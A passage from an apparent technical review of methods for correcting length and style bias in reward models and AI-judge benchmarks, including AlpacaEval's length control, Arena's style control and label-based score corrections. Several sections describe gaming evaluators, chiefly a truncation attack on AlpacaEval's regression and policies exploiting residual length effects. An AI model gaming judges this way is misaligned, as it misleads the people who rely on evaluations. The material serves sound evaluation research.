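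Huang and colleagues recognize that the assumption can fail, for example when every prompt asks for a concise answer. They therefore let the user multiply the curve by a constant $\gamma$, where 0 means no correction and 1 means the full correction. This makes the method more flexible, but the designer again chooses the size of the correction, as with $\alpha$.

Another problem is that the assumption is about two answers to the same prompt, while the curve averages over all prompts. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only score differences within a prompt, so scores for different prompts needn't be comparable. A reward model might score all essays higher than all one-line facts, even if length has no effect on its scores when it compares two essays. The curve would still rise with length, and subtracting it would penalize the longer essay.

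Something like this seems to happen in practice. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), the calibration cut the correlation between score and length across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037 but slightly raised it within prompts, which is where it matters when a reward model picks the best of several answers to one question. The overall trend can also mislead. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the models in Fein and colleagues' study, gives higher scores to longer answers across a broad benchmark, with a correlation of 0.267, even though it penalized padding in the maths test. Subtracting the upward trend would probably make it penalize padding more.

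### How much better is the fit?

On RewardBench, the local fit raised the scores of 33 reward models by about 2.9 points on average, though five models got worse, by about one point at most. The headline figure of 3.11 points comes from applying the fixed penalty first and then the fit. The penalty is linear in length, so it shouldn't affect a method that fits straight lines. If the penalty lowers every score by $\alpha\ell$, the fitted curve drops by $\alpha\ell$ too, and subtracting the curve cancels the penalty. The two runs must have differed in some other way, so the extra 0.2 points are weak evidence for combining the methods.

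RewardBench also violates the assumption. The shorter answer is the correct one 60% of the time there, and 90% in its hardest chat subset. Any correction that moves a reward model towards shorter answers therefore has an advantage on this benchmark. When Huang and colleagues varied $\gamma$, the average gain was largest at 1.4, a correction 40% larger than the supposed bias.

The fit's advantage over the penalty is clearer in two other measurements. The first is the absolute correlation between scores and length after the correction (0.29 with no correction). The second is gameability, which is how much a language model's win rate varies when it is asked to answer normally, in as much detail as possible, and as concisely as possible. The researchers tested five language models this way. The table gives the average for eight reward models with a strong length bias.

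| Correction | Correlation with length | Gameability |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 0.21 | 21.0% |
| Average within a fixed distance | 0.04 | 10.3% |
| Local fit | 0.02 | 10.1% |
| Penalty, then local fit | 0.02 | 18.1% |

The correlation with length is close to zero almost by construction, since the method subtracts the length trend from the same scores it was fitted on. This confirms that the trend is gone, but not that the scores still reflect quality. Gameability is a better test because it involves changing the answers, though the detail added to longer answers may be useful. Eurus-RM-7b, whose scores were too large for the fixed penalty to matter, had a gameability of 37.8% with the penalty and 11.8% with the fitted correction.

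Agreement with people is stronger evidence. The eight reward models ranked 184 language models, and the fitted correction generally made their rankings correlate better with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. The fixed penalty usually helped too, but it made one reward model's ranking worse.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether corrected scores make better training data. They took about 60,000 instructions, each with five answers from the language model they wanted to train, and used a reward model to pick the best and worst answers. They then trained the language model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't use a reward model during training. The table gives the trained models' win rates on AlpacaEval and the average length of their answers in characters.

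| Language model and reward model | Win rate, uncorrected | Win rate, local fit | Length, uncorrected | Length, local fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 41.8 | 51.4 | 2,404 | 1,867 |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 41.0 | 50.5 | 2,438 | 1,858 |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 62.8 | 69.5 | 2,365 | 1,798 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 63.2 | 70.5 | 2,106 | 1,780 |

These are large gains, but the fixed penalty achieved most of them. It reached 48.4 in the second pairing and 67.5 in the third, about two points less than the fitted correction. The five answers to each instruction came from the same language model and were similar in length, so a penalty of 0.001 per character happened to be moderate. The win rates also include their own length adjustment, which favours a model that has learned to write less. On eight ordinary benchmarks, where longer answers get no extra credit, DPO lowered the average scores,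 in one case from 63.7 to 55.3, and both corrections reduced the losses.

The same procedure works for other features that a program can count. Correcting for the number of headings, lists and bold phrases raised RewardBench scores by 1.9 points. Correcting for length and formatting together raised them by 2.6 points, less than correcting for length alone, perhaps because longer answers tend to have more formatting.

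### Learning the curve during training

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) introduces FiMi-RM, which moves the correction into the training of the reward model. Developers first train an ordinary reward model, which picks up a length bias. Next they train a small network that receives only the length of an answer and outputs a number meant to correlate as strongly as possible with the reward model's score. Finally, they continue training the reward model with a loss that adds the absolute correlation between its scores and the small network's output to the usual Bradley-Terry term. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps so that the small network can keep fitting whatever length bias remains.

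The learned curve was steep and nearly straight up to about 100 tokens (word pieces), then much flatter, and in places it sloped slightly downward. A fixed penalty chosen to suit short answers would be far too harsh on long ones. Zhao and colleagues say post-hoc calibration assumes a linear relation, but it fits lines only locally, so it could follow this curve too. They didn't compare the two methods, and it remains unclear whether learning the curve during training is better than subtracting it afterwards.

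FiMi-RM was compared with a fixed penalty on pairs of chatbot answers that people had judged. People preferred the longer answer in 58% of these pairs. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the reward model gave the higher score to the answer people preferred.

| Reward model | All pairs | People preferred the longer | People preferred the shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, uncorrected | 70.1 | 80.7 | 56.9 |
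| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed penalty | 70.5 | 79.8 | 59.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 69.8 | 73.6 | 65.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, uncorrected | 66.4 | 80.9 | 47.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, fixed penalty | 67.3 | 79.4 | 51.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, FiMi-RM | 67.3 | 69.1 | 66.4 |

FiMi-RM hardly changes how often the reward model agrees with people, but it changes which comparisons they disagree on. Whether that is an improvement depends on why people preferred the longer answers. If they did so out of habit, some of the uncorrected models' agreement came from copying a bias, but if the longer answers were better, FiMi-RM is discarding useful information. Zhao and colleagues say that human preference may not be fully independent of length, since people often have good reasons to like thorough answers.

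Relabeling 8,000 pairs for DPO with the corrected reward models raised the length-adjusted win rate from 58.6 to 62.2 for Qwen and from 57.4 to 59.5 for Gemma. The fixed penalty gave no real improvement, with 57.7 for Qwen and 57.8 for Gemma, although it performed strongly in Huang and colleagues' runs.

### A penalty plus a learned estimator

Process reward models score each step of a maths solution instead of the finished answer. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, found that these models gave steps higher scores after a language model had made them wordier without changing their content. Their correction adds a learned part to the fixed penalty. With the terms rearranged, the corrected score is

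$$r_{\text{CoLD}} = \sigma(b)\,(r - c) - \alpha\,\ell$$

where $r$ is the step's original score between 0 and 1, $\ell$ its length in tokens, and $\alpha$ and $c$ are constants that the designer sets. The number $b$ comes from a bias estimator, a small language model that reads the step and is meant to catch wordiness that a token count misses, such as redundant phrasing. The penalty is a safeguard for very long steps, where the estimator may be unreliable.

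The researchers train the estimator so that $b$ correlates with length, and the process reward model so that $r$ doesn't. CoLD still needs labels for right and wrong steps, many of them from people, to keep the combined score accurate. The researchers also give the estimator a scrambled version of the text, because otherwise $b$ partly reflects the quality of the reasoning and the correction removes that too.

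The designer's choice of the constant $c$ affects the direction of the learned correction as well as its strength. If $b$ rises with wordiness, the learned part lowers a wordy step's score only when $r$ is below $c$. When $r$ is above $c$, the learned part raises the score, and only the fixed penalty lowers it.

In the main test, each problem came with 16 solutions, eight originals and eight padded copies, and the process reward model had to pick the best. For solutions by Llama-3-70B, the average accuracy on two benchmarks was:

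| Correction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Fixed penalty only | 58.2% |
| Estimator only | 58.2% |
| Both, process reward model unchanged | 60.1% |
| Both, trained together | 61.5% |

A padded copy has the same content as its original, so choosing the original saves words but doesn't normally change accuracy. The accuracy gain must come from better choices between different solutions. The gain was smaller for solutions by two weaker models, 1.1 points for each. Zheng and colleagues also added the estimator and the penalty to three existing process reward models without retraining them. Accuracy rose by 0.5 to 2.2 points on Llama's solutions, but on another model's solutions it fell by 0.9 points with one of the three reward models.

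In the same test, post-hoc calibration lowered accuracy for all three sources of solutions, while the fixed penalty was roughly neutral. Very short steps often fail to convey valid reasoning, as Zheng and colleagues point out, so length and quality are related here and the assumption that they are independent is wrong. In such cases, a weak penalty can be safer than a fitted curve that removes the whole trend.

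### Separating the curve from correctness

Where a program can check which answers are correct, designers can drop the assumption that quality is independent of length. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used a network's prediction of whether a maths solution is correct as the reward. The average prediction fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth of solutions to 0.13 for those that reached the length limit. The share of correct solutions fell by a similar amount, from 0.92 to 0.14. A curve fitted to all the scores together would treat the whole drop as bias, even though most of it reflects real mistakes.

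They therefore looked at how scores change with length among solutions with the same outcome. For correct solutions, the average score still fell from 0.92 to 0.61 before the limit, and for incorrect ones from 0.37 to 0.17. A difference in length doesn't justify these drops. To correct for them, they divided 512 program-checked solutions into ten groups by length and estimated an offset for each group by comparing only solutions with the same outcome. Subtracting these offsets preserves the gap between correct and incorrect solutions.

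The correction leaves some length bias because it applies the same set of offsets to correct and incorrect solutions. Among correct solutions, the correlation between score and length shrank from −0.58 to −0.26, but among incorrect ones it went from −0.32 to +0.22, so longer wrong answers now tend to score higher. The chance that a correct solution outscores an incorrect one also fell slightly, from 0.959 to 0.941. A policy trained directly on these scores can exploit the remaining length effect.

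The offsets don't transfer automatically either. When the researchers lowered the length limit from 5,120 tokens to 4,096 and refitted the offsets on 512 new solutions, short and long solutions with the same outcome still differed by 0.049. They had to multiply the offsets by 1.7 to close the gap, and they could tell this was necessary only because they knew which solutions were correct.

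## What does a length-controlled win rate measure?

The AlpacaEval win rates in the previous section are already corrected for length. This correction adjusts a judge's verdicts instead of a reward model's scores. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues tried to estimate how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's.

AlpacaEval compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of the same baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, reads each pair of answers in random order and gives a probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities. AlpacaEval did not correct for length at first, because people in its data had a similar preference for longer answers. After it became a public leaderboard, the judge's preference proved far more exploitable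 than people's would have been.

### The regression

The correction starts with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from three terms:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = (\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x$$

Here $p$ is the probability that model $m$ beats the baseline $b$ on instruction $x$. The first term is the general difference between the two models. The second depends on the length difference divided by its standard deviation $s$. The function $\tanh$ flattens out, so a difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76, two as 0.96 and three as 0.995. The third term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction, $\gamma_x$, which matters more for some models than for others.

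Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulties from all models together. They then fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the other models' scores. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions.

Suppose a model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and $\phi_m = 1$, so the length term is 0.76. If the other terms are zero, the raw win probability is 0.68 and the corrected probability is 0.50. If the first term is instead −0.4, meaning the model is somewhat worse than the baseline, the raw probability is 0.59 and the corrected probability is 0.40, so the correction turns a narrow win into a loss.

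The data determine both the sign and the size of $\phi_m$, as with the fitted curves for reward models. If a judge penalizes padding, the correction would therefore tend to raise the scores of long answers.

### What has to be true

The justification for setting the term to zero is causal. The choice of model affects the verdict through length, because some models write more and the judge favors longer answers, and through everything else, such as accuracy and clarity. Statisticians call length a mediator here, and the regression is supposed to estimate the effect that doesn't pass through it.

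The length correction works only if no variable missing from the regression affects both the length of an answer and the judge's opinion of it. Suppose a model knows half of the test's subjects especially well. On those, its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the additional text is correct and useful. A judge with no length bias prefers these answers with probability 0.68. On the other subjects, the model matches the baseline in length and quality and wins half the time. Its raw win rate is 59%, and none of that is due to length bias. But a regression with $\phi_m = 1$ and all other terms zero fits these verdicts perfectly, so the corrected win rate is 50%. The instruction term helps only if general difficulty happens to correlate with what this model knows.

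The error can also go the other way. If a model rambles when it doesn't know the answer, its long answers lose, and the regression attributes those losses to length. The corrected score is then too high, because the model wouldn't have known those answers even if it had written less.

The AlpacaEval regression is less demanding than post-hoc calibration in one respect. It estimates $\phi_m$ by comparing a model's own answers with one another, so it allows for one model's answers being both longer and better than another's.

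However, *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), a paper on training methods, points out that a model has to produce both long and short answers before anyone can estimate how length affects its results. AlpacaEval doesn't check whether a model does this. If a model's answers are always much longer than the baseline's, the length term is nearly the same for every instruction, and the data can't separate the effect of length from the general difference between the models.

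The paper describes a likely case. One of its trained models wrote answers 1,883 characters longer on average than those of the model it started from, and its length-controlled win rate seemed too high. On MixEval-Hard, a test with reference answers, the same model improved by 2.5 points, the least of four models trained on different data. The paper suggests asking such models for shorter or longer answers, so that the regression has answers of different lengths to compare.

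### Does it work?

Dubois and colleagues ran the gameability test from the previous section on six models. The table shows how each win rate changes between the prompts for concise and detailed answers.

| Model | Raw win rate, concise to detailed | Length-controlled, concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 to 64.3 | 41.9 to 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 to 24.6 | 23.0 to 23.2 |
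| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 to 23.2 | 21.6 to 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 to 24.4 | 18.2 to 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 to 12.8 | 15.8 to 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 to 2.9 | 4.5 to 6.8 |

The baseline's range shrinks from 41 points to 10, and Mixtral's almost disappears. Gameability, measured as the spread relative to the score, falls from about 25% to 10%, partly because the scores went up. The correction helps the other models less. Claude 2.1 still gains 12 points by switching from concise to detailed answers, compared with 15 before the correction, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's range gets slightly wider. The remaining gains could be length bias that the regression missed, or the detailed answers could be better.

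Agreement with people is a separate test. With length control, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The correlation was already high, and the increase narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07). It also compares rankings of whole models, many of them far apart in ability, so it gives little evidence about individual verdicts.

The coefficients come entirely from the judge's verdicts, so the correction needs no human labels. Human votes serve only as a check, and they aren't a neutral standard because Arena's voters also favour long answers, as Arena's own analysis below shows. The better match with those votes suggests that the correction brings the judge's preference for long answers closer to the voters', which may still be too strong.

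Correcting for length raised the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, by 20 places in the ranking. A Mistral model from the company Snorkel, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, fell 8 places. Most of the models that fell furthest were open models trained with human feedback, which fits the suspicion that some developers had been exploiting the judge's length bias.

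### The truncation attack

A developer who knows how the regression works can create a false link between length and quality. The developer could take GPT-4's answers, keep those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut the rest to a few characters. The shortened answers would all lose and the others would win, so the regression would attribute the losses to shortness and predict that the model would do well at equal length.

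When Dubois and colleagues tried this, the raw win rate was 3.7%, as expected for a model that mostly outputs fragments, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. They then added regularization, which penalizes large values of $\phi_m$ during fitting. The fit now attributes poor results first to the general model term and only the remainder to length. This reduced the score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure, and had no noticeable effect on ordinary models.

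When a model always writes long answers, the data can't separate the general term from the length term, so the split depends on the regularization penalty. The penalty shifts weight toward the general term, so the model's corrected score may still include some of the effect of length. This could explain the suspiciously high score of the model whose answers grew by 1,883 characters.

Two simpler corrections already existed. The length-balanced win rate averages a model's win rate on answers longer than the baseline's with its win rate on shorter ones. The length-normalized win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference.

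| Score | Points gained by truncation | Gameability | Correlation with Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Length-normalized | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |

The balanced version is easy to exploit because a few good long answers can make up half the score. The normalized version resists truncation better than the regression. Dubois and colleagues preferred the regression for its results on the other two measures and because its output still behaves like a win rate. The baseline always scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns a score of 30% into 70%.

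### Training for the controlled score

Truncation is an artificial attack, but ordinary choices about length also change the score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained a version of Llama-3-8B to obey length limits and then varied the limit. The model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%, depending only on the limit. At the best setting, it scored about the same as Mistral Medium, a stronger commercial model. The paper objects that many questions have no obvious correct length, so the baseline's length is an arbitrary reference point.

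Researchers also use the score to choose between training methods. In *RainbowPO* (2024), Zhao, Winata and colleagues broke more than ten variants of DPO into components, tested which components helped, and combined the best. The resulting method raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 22.92% to 51.66%. The baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, scores 50% by definition. Read literally, the result would put an eight-billion-parameter model ahead of GPT-4 Turbo.

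A more cautious reading is that the model learned other features that the judge scores highly. The regression removes only the part of a preference that varies with length, so a model can still gain from formatting or a confident tone. In the DPO runs by Huang and colleagues described earlier, training that raised the length-controlled win rate lowered the average score on ordinary benchmarks. Neither result shows how much of the 51.66% is real improvement. The length-controlled win rate is still used, and *SP^2DPO* (2026), another DPO paper, reports it with the original procedure.

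### Style control for human votes

Chatbot Arena applies a similar regression to people. Its users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and a Bradley-Terry fit turns the votes into scores. In August 2024 LMSYS, the group that ran the site at the time, added style to this fit, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k w_k z_k$$

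The $\beta$ values are the models' scores. Each $z_k$ is a difference in style between the two answers, and $w_k$ is the effect of that difference on votes. The four features were length in tokens and the numbers of markdown headers, lists and bold phrases. For each feature, LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers' values by their sum. A 20-token gap is therefore 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520. A final rescaling makes the coefficients comparable.

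| Features in the fit | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has by far the largest effect. One unit of rescaled length gives an otherwise equal model a 56% chance of winning. Leaving length out of the fit more than triples the coefficient for lists, because longer answers tend to contain more lists. So a feature's apparent effect depends on which other features the designer includes.

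When the fit included all four features, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

Unlike AlpacaEval, Arena estimates one length coefficient for all models. A model that always writes long answers is then less of a problem, because the effect of length can be estimated from votes on other models. But the correction for length is the same for every model, whether its long answers contain more facts or more padding. The votes are used only to estimate how strongly people respond to style, and the designer decides that a fair comparison is one between answers of equal style. LMSYS acknowledged that an unmeasured cause could raise both length and quality, such as a step-by-step explanation for a reasoning question, and said it hoped to run randomized trials.

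### Features that the fit leaves out

Four features don't cover everything people mean by style. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, which a language model sorted into five classes from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Emojis made almost no difference. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama-4-Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

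The version of Llama that Meta released to the public was different from the experimental one. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena, as the site was then called, said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the public version and changed its rules. The model's drop in rank under the larger set of features suggests that its tone won it some votes, but doesn't show what Meta had optimized.

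Tone and votes can also have a common cause. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, and Chen and colleagues think this is because some users ask a model to insult them. If the request determines both the tone and the vote, a correction for negativity would penalize a model for doing what the user wanted.

A style correction also can't remove the advantage a developer gets by testing many variants in private and keeping the one with the best score. Part of that score is luck. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the effect at about 11 points on its rating scale after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says that it disappears as new votes come in.

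### Arena's corrections in 2026

The site, now called Arena, still uses style control. In April it released the full history of its leaderboards, and it lists the text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without the correction. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, a public software package from December 2025, includes the extension for style features. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another leaderboard based on human votes, which controls for length, markdown and loading time.

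Style effects don't necessarily carry over from one task to another. LMArena (2025) found that the style coefficients for text conversations stayed fairly stable from April to July 2025. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that style affected votes on search answers differently, so in August 2025 the site made the plain Bradley-Terry fit the default for the search leaderboard while it studied the difference.

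The list of features has also grown. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles partway through. Voters in these battles favoured the model on the left, and models had an advantage if the earlier replies came from the same company, so Arena added a term for each effect. The position term is easy to defend for the same reasons as swapping, but the company term is less clear-cut. In the 2025 data, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost less ground in follow-up questions when the previous answer came from another Gemini model, perhaps because it does continue such conversations better. A general ranking should probably still exclude this advantage, but someone who plans to use a single company's models throughout might want to know about it.

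In July 2026 Arena added a different kind of correction. "Rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do," it wrote in the announcement, but it was more worried that a polished answer can hide mistakes, so it now checks for them directly. Its system extracts the checkable claims from both answers in a battle, and search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena calibrates these probabilities using fact checks done by people. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factuality comparison, which counts for 25% of the final score. Human votes count for the other 75%.

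Because the system averages over claims, ten claims that are each 90% likely to be true score the same as two such claims, and length by itself does not lower the score. Across text battles, 87% of claims were true, and the models people preferred were only slightly more factual. Most of the models ranked highest by human vote score lower as factuality is given more weight.

The designer now uses judgment to choose the weight. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that an answer with a lot of information that is 90% true may help a reader more than a short one that is entirely true, and that a model can avoid all errors by claiming nothing. The factuality score is optional, but users can't change the 25% weight.

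## How can a few human labels correct a benchmark score?

The regressions behind AlpacaEval and Arena correct only for features that a designer has listed, such as length. A benchmark score is an average, so researchers can correct it without listing any features. If a judge wrongly accepts 150 answers out of 1,000 and wrongly rejects 50, the score is 10 percentage points too high, whether length, formatting or ignorance caused the mistakes. Researchers can estimate this error by having people label a sample of the answers and comparing those labels with the judge's verdicts. Wrong verdicts outside the sample stay wrong, so the method doesn't help determine whether a particular answer is right.

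### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

Rogan and Gladen published their estimator in 1978 as a way to estimate how many people have a disease when the screening test is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to judges that mark answers as right or wrong.

Let $\theta$ be the share of answers that people would call right. The judge accepts a right answer with probability $q_1$ and rejects a wrong one with probability $q_0$. Its raw score $p$ is the share of all answers that it accepts, which includes some wrong ones:

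$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the estimator:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose $q_0 = 0.7$ and $q_1 = 0.9$, and half of 1,000 answers are right. The judge accepts 450 of the 500 right answers and 150 of the 500 wrong ones, so the raw score is 0.60. The formula corrects this to 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50.

The same judge underrates very good systems. A system that is right 90% of the time gets a raw score of 0.84, and the two kinds of error cancel only when true accuracy is 0.75. Differences between systems also shrink, because each extra point of true accuracy adds only 0.6 points to the raw score. This 0.6 is the formula's denominator, which statisticians call Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Dividing by $J$ restores the differences but magnifies any error in the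 estimates of $p$, $q_0$ and $q_1$.

The formula works for pairwise judging too. "Right" then means that people prefer answer 1, and $\theta$ is the win rate.

### How many labels does it take?

The two error rates come from a calibration set with $m_1$ answers that people called right and $m_0$ that they called wrong. If the judge scores $n$ other answers, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

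$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

Verdicts are easy to collect, so a researcher can make the first term as small as they like by collecting more. The other two terms shrink only with more human labels. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues add small adjustments that keep the interval accurate when there are few labels. In the example, 1,000 verdicts and 100 labels of each type give an interval from about 0.40 to 0.60.

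Lee and colleagues estimate that about 200 labels are enough for an interval narrower than 0.1 with this judge. But the raw score in their example is 0.30, which corrects to zero, so the interval is cut off at its lower end. For a raw score of 0.60, the same formula gives about 650 labels, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. Labelling 385 random answers and ignoring the judge would give an equally narrow interval.

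The judge therefore has to be quite accurate before this correction saves any labels. When $q_0$ and $q_1$ are equal, both must be above 85%. At 90%, the correction beats human labels alone only for true scores between 0.17 and 0.83. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena data and none was accurate enough, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, where the comparisons were easier.

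A good choice of answers to label helps somewhat. For a judge with low error rates, the interval is shortest when

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}}$$

With a raw score of 0.40 and the judge from the example, 200 labels should cover about 144 wrong answers and 56 right ones. Most answers are wrong, so an error in estimating $q_0$ matters more than one in estimating $q_1$. The judge's error rates are unknown at the start, so Lee and colleagues first label a pilot sample, for example ten answers of each type, and use it to decide how to divide the remaining labels. This requires a way to find right and wrong answers before people label them, which not every project has.

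Lee and colleagues' main test used Chatbot Arena votes as the human labels and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. For each of six older models, they used 10% of its answer pairs for calibration and estimated its win rate on the rest. Across 100 random splits, the correction reduced the average bias for every model, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. The intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. With other judges, they also counted how often the scores ranked all six models correctly.

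| Judge | Share of pairs labelled | Right order, raw scores | Right order, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw scores already gave nearly the right ranking, and with few labels the noise from the correction did more damage than the bias.

### Prediction-powered inference

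A simpler correction skips the error rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small labelled sample with many predictions from any model. For a judge, the method adds the average difference between human labels and verdicts to the raw score:

$$\hat\theta = p + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(y_j - \hat y_j)$$

Here $y_j$ is the human label for answer $j$ and $\hat y_j$ is the judge's verdict, each 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If people accept 50% of the labelled answers and the judge accepts 60%, the average of $y_j - \hat y_j$ is −0.10, and adding it to a raw score of 0.60 gives 0.50. The method requires no assumptions about how the judge errs, but the labelled answers must be a random sample of the kind of answers being scored.

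The variance is $p(1-p)/n$ plus the variance of the differences divided by $m$, so it depends on how often the judge and people disagree. With an inaccurate judge, the result can be noisier than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) prevents this by giving the verdicts a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta = \bar y + \lambda\,(p - p_{\text{cal}})$$

where $\bar y$ is the share of labelled answers that people accept and $p_{\text{cal}}$ the share of them that the judge accepts. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight in the running example is 0.52. The formulas give these 95% margins for 200 labels and 1,000 further verdicts:

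| Method | Margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.069 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±0.103 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.068 |
| PPI++ | ±0.057 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples Rogan-Gladen has a higher variance than prediction-powered inference whenever the judge makes mistakes and the labelled answers are a random sample. Rogan-Gladen uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. It does not use the share of labelled answers that are right, which is itself an estimate of $\theta$.

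Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with labels for 10% of the pairs, or only 41 to 49 per comparison. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 for the original method and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan-Gladen. But the standard formula gives a width of about 0.24 to 0.26 for that many labels without a judge. The two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, had a $J$ between 0.14 and 0.46, and their verdicts seem to have added little or nothing.

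According to *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), any judge used this way can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. In the running example $\rho^2$ is 0.375, so 200 labels are equivalent to at most 320. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many labels a study needs to detect an effect of a given size.

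### When the labelled answers come from another test

The Rogan-Gladen correction has an advantage when the labels are old. A team might label 200 answers once and reuse those labels for every later test, even if the later answers are better or worse on average. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the cases used to estimate a correction and the cases it is applied to.

Suppose half of the labelled answers were right, but 80% of the new ones are. The judge's error rates are the same as before, so its raw score on the new test is 0.78. With large samples, the methods give:

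| Method | Estimate (truth 0.80) | What must be the same in both sets |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.50 | Share of right answers |
| Conditional calibration | 0.61 | Share of right answers among those accepted, and among those rejected |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.68 | Average difference between labels and verdicts |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.80 | The judge's error rates $1-q_0$ and $1-q_1$ |

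Conditional calibration replaces each verdict with the share of calibration answers with the same verdict that were right, here 75% for an accepted answer and 12.5% for a rejected one. Lee and colleagues ran simulations in which the share of right answers varied from 25% to 75% in the calibration set but stayed at 50% in the test set, and only the Rogan-Gladen correction remained unbiased.

The correction assumes that the judge's error rates depend only on whether the answer is right. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the answer's length or style could also affect them.

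### Error rates shared between systems

Suppose a second system is also right half the time, but it writes longer answers that fool the judge more often, so $q_0$ is 0.6 for this system instead of 0.7. Its raw score is 0.65, and correcting it with the first system's error rates gives (0.65 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.58. The two systems are equally good, but the correction has widened the gap caused by length bias from 5 points to 8.

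Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of this error. If system A's rates differ from the borrowed ones by $\Delta q_1$ and $\Delta q_0$, its corrected score is off by

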